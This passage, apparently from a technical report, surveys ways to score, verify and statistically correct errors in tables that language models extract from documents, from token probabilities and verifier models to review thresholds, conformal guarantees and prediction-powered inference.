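Some services return the probability of each token along with the text, which makes this the cheapest signal. The usual score is an average over the tokens of a value, but an average can hide one doubtful token. Suppose an address has 20 tokens, 19 with a probability of 0.99 and one with 0.30 because the model was unsure whether the street was a "Pike" or a "Pkwy". The geometric mean is

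0.99^(19/20) × 0.30^(1/20) ≈ 0.93

which looks safe. The lowest probability in the value would be a better warning. When Kumar gave a classifier the lowest probability, the spread and similar statistics, the AUC rose to 0.880, although some of that gain came from the training.

Token probabilities measure how likely the model is to write each token, given the text it received. If OCR has already turned 75 into 57, a model that copies the 57 faithfully will give the wrong value a very high probability. Constrained decoding can also distort the score. Software that reports probabilities after masking would make the invented headcount in the earlier example look better supported than it was.

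Many users cannot get token probabilities. When Goh and Mueller ran their tests, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's models did not return them.

### Agreement between repeated runs

A user can also run the same prompt several times, with enough randomness for the outputs to differ, and score each value by the share of runs in which it appears. If four runs out of five give 75 and one gives 57, 75 scores 0.8. This works with any model, but five runs take five times as much compute as one. They also allow only a few different scores, so many fields tie.

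Repeating a task exposes random slips much better than consistent misreadings. For example, the model that listed 19 of 20 cycling results left out the same row each time it recounted. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models with higher self-consistency were more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes, even after controlling for benchmark performance. That study compared answers to related prompts, not repeats of one prompt, but its finding is another reason not to treat consistency as evidence of accuracy.

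To compare whole records, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *STED and Consistency Scoring*, developed the semantic tree edit distance (STED) at Amazon Web Services. It treats two JSON outputs as trees, pairs their most similar branches regardless of order, and adds up the cost of the differences. Field names such as "user_name" and "userName" count as equivalent, while numbers must match exactly. At each level of the tree, the similarity is

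1 − min(1, (d + 0.1u) / m)

where d is the total cost of the differences between paired items, u is the difference in the number of items, and m is the number of items in the larger output.

STED is poorly suited to finding a single wrong cell. If a wrong number carries a penalty of 1, two flat records that differ in one number have a similarity of 0.86 with seven fields and 0.98 with 42. The penalty for missing items is even smaller. By this formula, a list that has lost half its rows still scores 0.95 against the full list. In Wang and colleagues' tests, records with changed meanings averaged 0.954, only slightly below the 0.981 for reworded records. *Object Aligner* (2026), which presents a competing method, points out that STED returns a single number and has no settings for individual fields.

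Wang and colleagues then turn the similarities into a consistency score. They ran 75 prompts ten times each on six models at each of several levels of randomness. The score is

(1 / (1 + 2σ))²⁰

where σ is the standard deviation of the similarities divided by its largest possible value. The power of 20 makes the score very sensitive: it is 0.67 when σ is 0.01 and 0.15 when σ is 0.05. But the formula measures how much the similarities vary, not how high they are. If every pair of runs had a similarity of only 0.5, the score would be a perfect 1. The paper also defines a plain average of the similarities, which avoids this problem. Neither version involves the truth, so a model that wrote 57 in all ten runs would get full marks.

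Prompting a model in two different ways may reveal more errors than using the same prompt twice. Kumar's method uses one prompt that requests each field by name and another that asks the model to report the values it finds in the document. With the first, the model tends to give a value even when the document has none, so a headcount for Farrow Mills that appeared only in that output would be suspicious. With the second, it tends to miss inconspicuous values. Adding the second prompt's output raised the classifier's AUC from 0.911 to 0.928.

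### Mistakes that different models share

Comparing two models should catch errors that one model makes every time, provided that the other does not make them too. The main objection to the method is that models often make the same errors, and there is good evidence for this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. In a second set with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

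Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, so it helps to choose models from different companies. But accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed, so the problem may grow as models improve. In October 2026, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reported that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

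These percentages are not the share of errors that a comparison would miss, because that also depends on how often both models fail on the same field. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 fields wrong, and give the same wrong value in 60% of the fields that both get wrong:

| | Both wrong | Same wrong value | Fields that disagree | First model's errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models fail independently | 10 | 6 | 184 | 6% |
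| Models mostly fail on the same fields | 60 | 36 | 104 | 36% |

The second pair misses six times as many errors as the first, but its output could look better because it produces fewer disagreements. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure that accounts for both effects. It divides the number of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. The result is 3% for the first pair and 26% for the second.

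Multiple-choice tests may overstate how often models make the same error in extraction, because they offer every model the same few wrong answers. Two models that misread a long number at random will rarely produce the same result. However, a document can also contain plausible wrong answers, such as the figure in the next column or a table that a later amendment replaces. These may explain the identical scores on some *ExtractBench Pro* documents. Agreement between models is therefore good evidence that they did not misread a value at random, but much weaker evidence that they followed the right rule for choosing it.

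Disagreement among models is also more useful for finding doubtful answers than for correcting them. On the Colombian questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. All 15 models were wrong on only 1.6% of the questions, so another model had the right answer for at least 83% of the best model's errors. Flagging every disagreement among the 15 models would catch those errors, but it would also flag many correct answers.

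### Verifier models

A verifier model receives the document, the instructions, the schema and the finished record, and judges whether the record is correct. In the simplest version, a model rates its own answer. How well this works depends on the model. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026) reports that, on shop receipts, self-rating had an AUC of 0.845 for Claude Sonnet 5 but 0.610 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which used only 13 different confidence values.

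A separate verifier can judge the whole record at once, score every field in one call, or examine each field in its own call. Goh and Mueller found that a verifier judging the whole record missed mistakes in some fields. Separate calls ranked errors better than one call scoring every field, but a record with 50 fields requires 50 calls.

Their own method, CONSTRUCT, published in March 2026, makes five calls however many fields there are. The calls run in parallel, and none depends on the results of the others. There are three kinds:

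- One call argues why the record might be wrong, then scores the whole record from 0 to 100.
- Two calls score every field. One uses a scale from 0 to 100 and the other uses five labels from "Certain" (1) to "Likely Incorrect" (0).
- Two calls list the fields that seem wrong, then score the whole record. A field on the list gets 0.1 and every other field gets 0.9.

After converting everything to a scale from 0 to 1, the software averages the four scores for each field. The record also needs a single score, which should be low if even one field is wrong. For each of the two calls that score every field, the software takes the harmonic mean:

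n / (1/S₁ + 1/S₂ + … + 1/Sₙ)

Here n is the number of fields and S₁ to Sₙ are their scores. It then averages the two results with the three scores for the whole record.

The invoice example shows why the harmonic mean is useful. The model had the vendor and currency right but the date and amount wrong, and the four field scores were 0.99, 0.03, 0.16 and 0.98. Their ordinary mean is 0.54, which suggests a record of middling quality. Their harmonic mean is

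4 / (1.01 + 33.33 + 6.25 + 1.02) ≈ 0.10

In a harmonic mean, a very low score has a large reciprocal, so it dominates the sum and pulls the result towards the lowest score. The published score for the whole invoice is 0.18, not 0.10, because the method applies the harmonic mean to each call separately and includes the scores for the whole record.

The invoice scores appear to be illustrative. Two of the four scores for each field can only be 0.1 or 0.9, so the average of all four must lie between 0.05 and 0.95, unless some of the calls time out. Unlike the invoice example, the paper's other examples stay within this range.

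The harmonic mean is less effective at flagging errors in records with many fields. If one field scores 0.05 and the rest score 0.95, the harmonic mean is 0.17 for four fields but 0.72 for 56 fields. A threshold that works for invoices could therefore pass a faulty record with many more fields. In a dataset with 56 kinds of personal information, GPT-4.1 mini recorded someone's sex as "sex" because a message mentioned a sex education seminar. That field scored 0.05, but the record scored 0.41.

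CONSTRUCT also scores only top-level fields, so a list of 1,000 rows would get one score unless the user submitted the rows separately. It can still catch an invented entry in a short list. In an insurance claim about a customer's fall in a shop, the model added an insured object, "OBJ-000001", that the caller had never mentioned, and CONSTRUCT scored the list of objects 0.25.

### How well CONSTRUCT performed

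Goh and Mueller tested CONSTRUCT on financial text, personal information, insurance claims and small data tables. GPT-4.1 mini verified records written by five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In their charts, CONSTRUCT had the highest AUC for whole records on every dataset and for every model, ahead of token probabilities and a single verifier call. It also ranked individual fields better than a single call or a separate call for each field. The verifier evidently does not have to be stronger than the model it checks.

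A second test measured precision (the share of checked records that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong records found). If a dataset has 40 wrong records, for example, a reviewer checks the 40 with the lowest scores, so precision and recall are equal. CONSTRUCT again came first on every dataset, for records and for fields. Removing any one of the five calls lowered its AUC by 3.2% to 5.7%, and adding more calls raised it by less than 1%.

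Goh and Mueller's company sells trust scores for model output, and the two chose the datasets and the competing prompts. The insurance dataset seems small, since its published percentages are consistent with about 30 documents. The paper describes companies that review only 1% to 5% of cases by hand. Reviewing that share of the paper's own datasets would leave most of the errors in place, because even the best model for each dataset got only 40% to 77% of records entirely right.

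They built these datasets because every public benchmark they examined had a substantial number of wrong or inconsistent answers in its answer key. One key gave the date of an examination as a person's date of birth. Another gave the end date of a lease as "five years". Such mistakes are especially harmful in tests of error detectors, because correctly flagging a wrong value counts as a false alarm if the key contains the same value. Two of the four datasets are corrected versions of old ones, and the other two are new.

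A verifier can share mistakes with the model it checks, just as two extraction models can. Kim and colleagues used leading models to grade others and found that each grader overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. It also underestimated the accuracy of models more accurate than itself. A team that uses a verifier to estimate a model's error rate should therefore have people check a sample as well.

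### Planted errors in spreadsheets

Another way to test a verifier is to plant known errors. *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (Thorne, 2025) introduced a set of tests called FLARE, which includes a computer chip factory's profit-and-loss sheet with 12 planted errors. Of the 20 models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12, GPT-4.5 found 11 and GPT-4o mini found two. The models often noticed wrong formulas but missed simpler faults, such as a unit price of 50 that should have been 500.

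A harder test used formulas for classifying triangles, with four planted errors. Models earned one point for finding each error and another for fixing it. Meta AI scored highest, with three points out of eight, and GPT-4.5 scored zero. No model detected that two formulas returned the wrong side of the triangle. Success on an ordinary business sheet was a poor predictor of performance on abstract logic.

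The scores count errors found but not false alarms, so they show little about how much checking a user would save. There was only one sheet of each kind, and the paper lists one model, o3-mini, in two groups with different scores for the triangle test. Current models are far stronger, so the factory sheet would probably no longer distinguish between the best ones.

### Grounding a value in its source

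Grounding means linking a value to the place in the document that supports it, such as a page and a box drawn around the text. A reviewer can then check the value quickly, and software can flag any value with no location. In the running example, a search of the document for each value would flag Dunmore Paper's 57 and Farrow Mills's 450 employees, provided that neither number appears elsewhere. It would miss Belmar Foods' wrong country, because Canada is in the document, and the null that replaced Farrow Mills's revenue, because a null contains no value to search for.

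Short values can match the source by accident. For example, a quantity of 2 may appear in eight places on a receipt. Gurram therefore divides the match score by the number of equally good matches, which gives that 2 a score of 0.125. In Claude Sonnet 5's output, 60.7% of fields had a location in the source, and those fields were right 35 percentage points more often than the rest. Overall accuracy was 49.0%, which implies about 63% for fields with a location and 28% for fields without one. A location is a useful signal, but more than a third of values with one still counted as wrong.

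Even the best systems locate values less reliably than they extract them. In *ExtractBench Pro*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues count a value as grounded if it is correct and its box overlaps an accepted box by at least half of their combined area. GPT-6 Astra had the highest scores on both measures, 96.3% for value F1 and 72.2% for grounding F1, but its grounding varied greatly between types of document:

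| Main challenge | Value F1 | Grounding F1 | Values with a box in the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation rules | 97.2% | 92.2% | 77% |
| Custom terminology | 99.5% | 63.5% | 100% |
| Totals and counts with conditions | 89.3% | 33.3% | 66% |
| Diagrams | 98.0% | 87.1% | 20% |
| Charts and maps | 94.7% | 87.8% | 7% |
| Very long single pages | 99.7% | 14.0% | 100% |

The grounding scores for diagrams and charts are high but cover few of the values in them. The two overall scores also come from different sets of documents, because only 81 of the 100 documents have boxes.

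Calculated values are hard to trace to a source because they may not appear anywhere in the document. In the report on television programmes described earlier, one correct answer is 254 points, the sum of 192, 27 and 35. The 192 comes from a table on page 7 after applying limits from page 9, and the other two numbers come from a table on page 8. Full evidence for the total would have to cite all three pages, plus the definition on page 2 that determines which items count. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that systems tended to cite labels printed in the document and omit the evidence for calculated fields. A user can avoid part of the problem by asking the model for the individual numbers and their locations, then adding them up in code.

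Grounding cannot show that a value belongs to the right row or, as with the outdated shareholding described earlier, that it is still current.

### Choosing a review threshold

Once every field has a score, someone has to decide which fields to check. This requires a sample with known answers, because a score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance of being right. Suppose people check 200 extracted fields and find 20 errors:

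| Score | Fields | Wrong | Error rate in this band | Error rate if the user accepts this band and all above it | Same, with one error added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 80 | 1 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 50 | 2 | 4.0% | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 40 | 5 | 12.5% | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| Below 0.80 | 30 | 12 | 40.0% | 10.0% | 10.4% |

If the user will tolerate errors in 5% of accepted fields, a threshold of 0.80 seems acceptable, at 4.7%. But a small sample can be lucky. A common safeguard adds one imaginary wrong field to the accepted ones:

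(1 + errors accepted) / (1 + fields accepted) ≤ 5%

At 0.80 this gives 9/171, or 5.3%, which is too high. At 0.90 it gives 4/131, or 3.1%. The user would therefore accept the 65% of fields that score at least 0.90 and check the other 35%.

The best threshold also depends on costs. If checking a field costs $0.50 and an accepted error costs $10, a band is worth checking when more than 5% of its fields are wrong. The best threshold is then again 0.90, with a total cost of $65 for the 200 fields, if reviewers correct every error they see. A threshold of 0.80 would cost $95 because it accepts a band in which one field in eight is wrong, even though the average error rate among accepted fields is low. If an accepted error cost $20, the best threshold would be 0.95.

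A similar calculation can show that a reported accuracy is impossible. Kumar reports 99.1% accuracy on the 80% of invoice fields with the highest scores. Only 73.4% of all the fields were right, so even if that 80% included every correct field, its accuracy would be 73.4/80, or about 92%. Elsewhere the paper reports the 99.1% for the "top confidence band", which is possible only if the band contains less than three quarters of the fields.

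### What conformal methods can guarantee

Conformal methods use a sample with known answers to set a threshold with a statistical guarantee for new data. A simple example is the rule with one added error, which in theory keeps the expected error rate among accepted fields below the chosen limit if the new fields resemble the sample and the fields are interchangeable. The guarantee does not cover any particular field or batch.

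Gurram of Zasti AI tested several guarantees on 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from the text of 800 receipts. The error limit was 10%, and each result is an average over 40 random splits of the receipts into calibration and test halves.

| Guarantee | Fields accepted | Error rate among them | Trials above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expected error rate is at most 10% | 31.8% | 9.6% | 47.5% |
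| The error rate in a group of fields is at most 10%, with 90% confidence | 17.1% | 6.8% | 3% |
| The same, corrected for errors that cluster in documents | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| The average error rate per document is at most 10%, with 90% confidence | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

The first guarantee holds only on average, and nearly half of the trials exceeded the limit. Only the last one's assumptions fit real documents, but it accepts very little. It accepted nothing in 19 of the 40 trials, and counting those as error-free lowers its average error rate.

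The assumptions fail mainly because errors cluster within documents, so fields from one receipt provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated fields. Gurram estimates that clustering roughly halves the effective sample size. A user should therefore count documents as well as fields when deciding how many to label, and keep all fields from one document in the same half.

Two other faults can make a threshold misleading. When Gurram trained a scoring model and chose its threshold on the same fields, the threshold accepted 41.6% of the test fields, but 12.7% of those were wrong and 95% of the trials exceeded the limit. Using separate documents for the two steps fixed this. Tied scores are the other problem, because a threshold must accept all the fields with the same score or none. When one signal was accidentally missing, large groups of fields had identical scores, and almost no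 fields qualified for a guarantee.

An answer key that marks correct values as wrong also makes the threshold too strict, so people check fields that don't need checking. Three people rechecked 149 accepted fields and found only two errors (1.3%), although the automatic key had marked nearly 10% of accepted fields wrong.

A threshold also has to suit the model. When Gurram repeated the process with new samples, the average error rate stayed below 10%, but the share of accepted fields fell to 16.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14.9% for Qwen2.5-14B. Changing the model, prompt or kind of document therefore requires a new labelled sample.

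## How wrong cells change an analysis

Any review threshold lets some wrong values through. How much harm they do depends on what the user calculates from the table. Suppose someone analyses the generated table of six companies without correcting it, and the software reads the text "120" as a number. Common operations then give these results:

| Operation | Correct table | Generated table |
|---|---|---|
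| Filter: revenue above $100 million | Arden, Corvane | Arden, Corvane |
| Filter: revenue above $60 million | Arden, Belmar, Corvane, Dunmore | Arden, Belmar, Corvane |
| Join to a list of exchange rates | Six matches | Five matches, one of them wrong |
| Group: revenue in Canada | $75 million | $96 million |
| Sum of revenue | $973 million | $310,591 million |
| Average revenue | $162 million | $62,118 million |
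| Rank: largest company | Arden Tools | Corvane Shipping |
| Regression: revenue per extra employee | +$131,000 | −$41.5 million |

The first filter still returns the right companies because Corvane's correct revenue is also above $100 million. The second omits Dunmore Paper because the table lists its revenue as 57 instead of 75.

A join combines two tables by matching a shared field, here the currency code. No code matches "kroner", so an ordinary join drops Corvane without warning. Eskel Software's wrong code does match, so the German company gets the Swiss exchange rate. Dropping Corvane also removes the 310000, so the remaining revenues add up to $591 million. That looks much more believable than $310,591 million, but it is 39% below the correct total. A join can also copy an error into many rows. If another table lists 200 orders from Belmar Foods, joining the two tables puts all 200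 in Canada instead of Brazil.

The regression fits a straight line to revenue and headcount for the five companies that have both figures. Corvane has fewer employees than average, so its inflated revenue changes the slope from positive to negative.

One scale error can dominate a larger table too. If 100 companies each have revenue of $50 million and one entry is 1,000 times too large, the mean is

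(99 × 50 + 50,000) / 100 = $549.5 million

The median is still $50 million. But a median doesn't help someone who needs a total, and it will also be wrong if a misread heading has multiplied every value in the column.

Rankings are especially vulnerable to wrong cells because they select extreme values. If 1,000 companies have revenues between $10 million and $900 million, and a table lists ten of them at 1,000 times their true revenue, those ten will fill the top ten even though 99% of the revenue figures are correct.

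### Leaving the repair to another model

Another language model increasingly does the analysis, and it might notice such errors and allow for them. In October 2026, Zhang, Fan and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, using 154 questions about tables with planted errors, such as missing values, outliers and inconsistent formats. Human reviewers had found the cells that mattered to each question. They replaced a value if the rest of the table showed what it should be, and otherwise removed the row.

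Three models answered each question from the original table, from a table with the wrong cells marked, and from a repaired table. With the marked table came an instruction to follow the same rule as the reviewers. These are the shares of correct answers when the models could run code:

| Model | Original table | Errors marked | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 46.8% | 56.5% | 98.1% |
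| MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.3% | 33.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 47.4% | 58.4% | 97.4% |

Repairing the errors instead of marking them raised accuracy by 39.0 to 59.1 percentage points. Marking them added only 8 to 11 points, and those gains could be due to chance. The models almost always answered correctly from a repaired table, so their main difficulty was handling the errors, not doing the calculation. The marks may have added to this difficulty, because they surrounded numbers with text that the code then had to remove. None of the three models was among the strongest of October 2026, so the gap is probably smaller for the strongest ones.

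When the errors were not marked, the models first had to find them, and the order of the rows affected how well they did. When GPT-5 Mini read the table without code, it found every relevant row 43.9% of the time if those rows were near the top and 60.6% if they were near the bottom. Zhang, Fan and colleagues then built a workflow that inspects five shuffled copies of the table and gives the model detailed repair instructions. On a larger set of 313 questions, it raised the accuracy of five models by 3.8 to 18.5 points, but the best score was 67.7%.

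Passing on a table with a warning is therefore a poor substitute for repairing it, which is best done while the source document is still available. In the running example, a later model given a warning that Dunmore's 57 was wrong could calculate 75 from the headcount and the revenue per employee. It could not recover Farrow Mills's revenue, because the correct figure, 54, appears only in the document. Dropping that row would raise the average revenue from $162 million to $184 million.

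### Counting with a model-coded column

Many generated columns contain categories, such as whether an annual report mentions a lawsuit. Two rates describe the errors in such a column. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model finds, and specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves out.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports mention a lawsuit, and the model detects these mentions with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It finds 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900. The column then shows 135 reports that mention a lawsuit, or 13.5%, when the true share is 10%. The total is 35% too high, although 94.5% of the cells are right.

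Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models:

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.085 / 0.85 = 0.10

This correction recovers the 10% but doesn't show which 45 reports the model flagged by mistake. It is also unstable when the denominator is small, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 50%, the denominator is 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the measured share moves the corrected share by ten points.

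Rare categories are harder to count accurately. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers a platform where 0.1% of content breaks the rules and a model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In 100,000 posts, the model would find 90 of the 100 violations but also flag about 100 innocent posts, so the count would be 90% too high.

The correction requires a very precise estimate of the specificity. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from different peer reviewers were similar. On a test set, it wrongly labelled three of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar, which is compatible with a true error rate of about 1% to 9%. If the model labelled 5% of all pairs as similar, the corrected share would be 2.1% using the observed error rate and 4.6% using a rate of 1%. A rate of 9% would give a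 negative share. The researchers included this uncertainty in their published intervals, but they still had to assume that the error rates were the same across all 65,704 pairs.

### Random errors and errors related to the question

If the model's error rates are the same in every group, differences between groups shrink but keep their direction. With the rates above, groups with true shares of 10% and 20% would appear to have shares of 13.5% and 22%. The difference falls from 10 points to 8.5 because it is multiplied by the same 0.85 used in the correction.

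In a regression on numeric variables, random errors in the outcome make the slope less certain but don't change it on average. Random errors in an explanatory variable pull the slope towards zero. If their variance is a quarter of the variable's true variance, the slope shrinks to 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, of its correct size.

Errors related to the variables under study are more dangerous because they can create a difference where none exists. Suppose lawsuits appear in 10% of both German and English reports, and sensitivity is 90% in both languages, but specificity is 95% for German and 99% for English. The column will then show lawsuits in 13.5% of German reports and 9.9% of English ones. With 1,000 reports in each language, this false difference would be statistically significant in a standard test (p ≈ 0.01).

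A larger table reduces chance variation but leaves the 3.6-point gap unchanged, so the false difference looks more certain. Single estimates have the same problem. The measured share of 13.5% has a 95% interval of ±2.1 points with 1,000 reports and ±0.2 points with 100,000, but both intervals are centred on the wrong number. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, borrow the phrase "precisely inaccurate" for such results. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulation in which labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

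Correcting each language's figure with its own error rates would recover the true 10% for both. Using the average specificity of 97% for both would widen the gap between them from 3.6 to 4.1 points, so correcting with an overall accuracy figure can make a comparison worse.

Small differences may disappear even with a separate correction. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) describes a difference of about two points between two sets of 300 model-labelled cases. Changing seven of the 600 labels would remove it. If the measured share in each set could be off by five points, the true difference could be from −7.7 to +12.3 points.

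### Wrong conclusions in social science

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of these effects. The title adapts "p-hacking", which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. In LLM hacking, the researcher varies the model or the prompt instead, deliberately or not.

The researchers repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Using 18 models and 199 prompts, they collected 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups, for example whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels for the same texts.

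| Source of labels | False differences | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The first column covers hypotheses for which human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two cover those for which human labels did show one. The overall risk is the average of the two groups' error rates. The reported rate of wrong conclusions, 31% to 50%, can therefore differ from the share of all hypotheses that led to wrong conclusions if the groups are not equally large.

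Some of the wrong conclusions are less serious because the evidence has hardly changed. For example, a conclusion counts as wrong if human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and model labels give 0.06. The rate of false differences approached 70% when the human p-value was just above 0.05. But wrong conclusions remained common far from that threshold, and for several tasks and models, the model labels did more damage to the analysis than random errors at the same accuracy. This suggests that the models' labeling errors often differed between the groups being compared.

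On one task, some labels led to wrong conclusions half the time despite an F1 of 93%. Estimates of an effect's size were even less reliable than estimates of its direction. When GPT-4o's labels correctly showed a significant difference, only 2.7% of the estimated sizes were within 10% of the size that human labels gave.

A researcher who wanted a particular result could choose a combination of model and prompt that produced a false difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real one, hid 98.1% of the real differences or reversed 68.3% of them. The number of combinations explains much of this. Each hypothesis had at least 90, and 90 independent tests with a 5% error rate would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. Even with only the seven best models, false differences were possible for 69.7% of the hypotheses.

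The choice of model mattered more than the style of prompt. Within the Llama family, going from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters reduced the overall risk by about 14 points, and going to 70 billion reduced it by another five. Adding examples or detail to the prompt accounted for less than 1% of the variation that Baumann and colleagues could explain, though they could explain only 15% of the total. These are also average effects, so a change of wording can still reverse an individual result.

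Other studies also found that results depend on the model. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reanalysed an experiment on teaching pupils to write scientific arguments, using eight models in turn to score the essays. The estimated benefit was 0.11 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.22 with Gemma 3 27B. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), six models compared the same pairs of business models, and the result depended on the choice of model in 90% of cases.

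Newer models are much more accurate than any of these, so their labels should lead to fewer wrong conclusions. But a researcher can find out how many only by checking labels from the study in question.

### Correcting an estimate with a hand-checked sample

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines a large table of model values with a small random sample that people have checked. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this formula for a mean:

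estimate = mean of the model's values + mean of (correct value − model's value) in the checked sample

The second term measures the model's average error, and adding it removes the bias. Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which they call the "difference estimator". The newer work extends it to medians, regressions and other calculations, with confidence intervals that are valid whatever errors the model makes.

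Suppose the model flags lawsuits in 13.5% of 10,000 reports, and the true share is again 10%. Researchers check another 400 reports, chosen at random from the same collection. By chance, 46 of these (11.5%) mention a lawsuit, slightly more than expected. The model finds 41 of them and wrongly flags 18 others, so it flags 59 in total (14.75%). The average error is (46 − 59)/400, or −3.25 points, and the estimate is

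13.5% − 3.25% = 10.25%

The 95% interval is

±1.96 × √(0.0564/400 + 0.1168/10,000) ≈ ±2.4 points

where 0.0564 is the variance of the errors in the sample and 0.1168 is the variance of the model's values.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model's values alone | 13.5% | ±0.7 points |
| Hand-checked sample alone | 11.5% | ±3.1 points |
| PPI | 10.25% | ±2.4 points |
| PPI++ | 10.6% | ±2.1 points |

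The model's values alone give the narrowest interval, but that interval excludes the true 10%. PPI does better than the hand-checked sample alone because it can partly correct for chance error in that sample. The model flagged a larger share of reports in the sample than in the full collection, which suggests that the sample contained too many lawsuits.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, refined the method by adjusting how much weight the model gets. Their formula is

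estimate = hand-checked mean + λ × (model's mean in the full table − model's mean in the sample)

When λ is 0, the model has no influence, and when λ is 1, the result is ordinary PPI. The data determine where λ falls between 0 and 1. Here λ is about 0.7, which gives 11.5% + 0.7 × (13.5% − 14.75%) ≈ 10.6%.

### Correcting a regression

Design-based supervised learning (DSL), which Egami and colleagues developed for social scientists, replaces each label with a corrected number that can go into an ordinary regression:

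corrected value = g + (R/π) × (Y − g)

Here g is a prediction of the correct label, based on the model's label and other information about the document. R is 1 if a person checked the document and 0 otherwise, π is the probability that the document is chosen for checking, and Y is the person's label.

If people check one report in 25, π is 0.04. An unchecked report with a prediction of 0.7 keeps the value 0.7. A checked report with the same prediction becomes 0.7 + 25 × 0.3 = 8.2 if it mentions a lawsuit, and 0.7 − 25 × 0.7 = −16.8 if it doesn't. These values are meaningless individually, but if only 60% of all reports with this prediction mention a lawsuit, the corrected values of those reports average about 0.6. A regression that uses the corrected values therefore has no systematic error in a large sample, even if g is a poor prediction.

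Egami and colleagues tested DSL on 18 datasets. In one, an older model had labelled 500 texts as misinformation or not, with 77.6% accuracy. The share of misinformation estimated from its labels alone was off by 9.0 percentage points, and the 95% intervals contained the true share in only 0.6% of trials. With DSL and 100 hand labels, the intervals contained the true share in 96.2% of trials. DSL's typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the 100 hand labels alone, a gain equivalent to about 35 extra hand labels.

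### Assumptions and sample sizes

Both methods depend on how people choose the rows to check. The simplest design is a random sample in which every row has the same chance of being checked. DSL also allows unequal chances, provided the researcher knows each row's chance and none is zero. A team that checks every field with a low confidence score and no others breaks this rule and learns nothing about errors in the high-scoring fields. Adding a random sample of the high-scoring fields would fix this.

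Neither method works if a row's chance of having a correct label depends on the unknown value itself. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that even an analysis of only the hand-labelled rows is biased in this case. This could happen if companies with lawsuits were less willing to release the documents needed for checking.

As with review thresholds, the checked rows must not be used to build the model. Song and colleagues found that reusing them makes the intervals too narrow. Choosing a prompt because it does well on those rows probably has a similar effect.

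The hand labels can also be wrong. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends DSL to the common case where ordinary coders label a sample and an expert reviews part of it. The method uses the expert's decisions to correct the coders' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the model's. In simulations, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert's labels. The expert has to review some of the rows on which the coders agree, because coders can agree on a wrong label.

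The original version of DSL corrects a regression for errors in the outcome variable, but not for errors in an explanatory variable, such as a misread headcount used to predict revenue. Neither method repairs individual cells, so neither helps someone who has to pay a particular invoice.

How many checks are needed depends on the precision required. For an interval of ±2 points in the lawsuit example, PPI would need about 520 checked reports if the table were very large, compared with about 860 for hand-checking alone. Halving the interval requires four times as many checks. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) includes software for these calculations. Comparing groups requires enough checked rows in each group, and errors that cluster within documents raise the number further.

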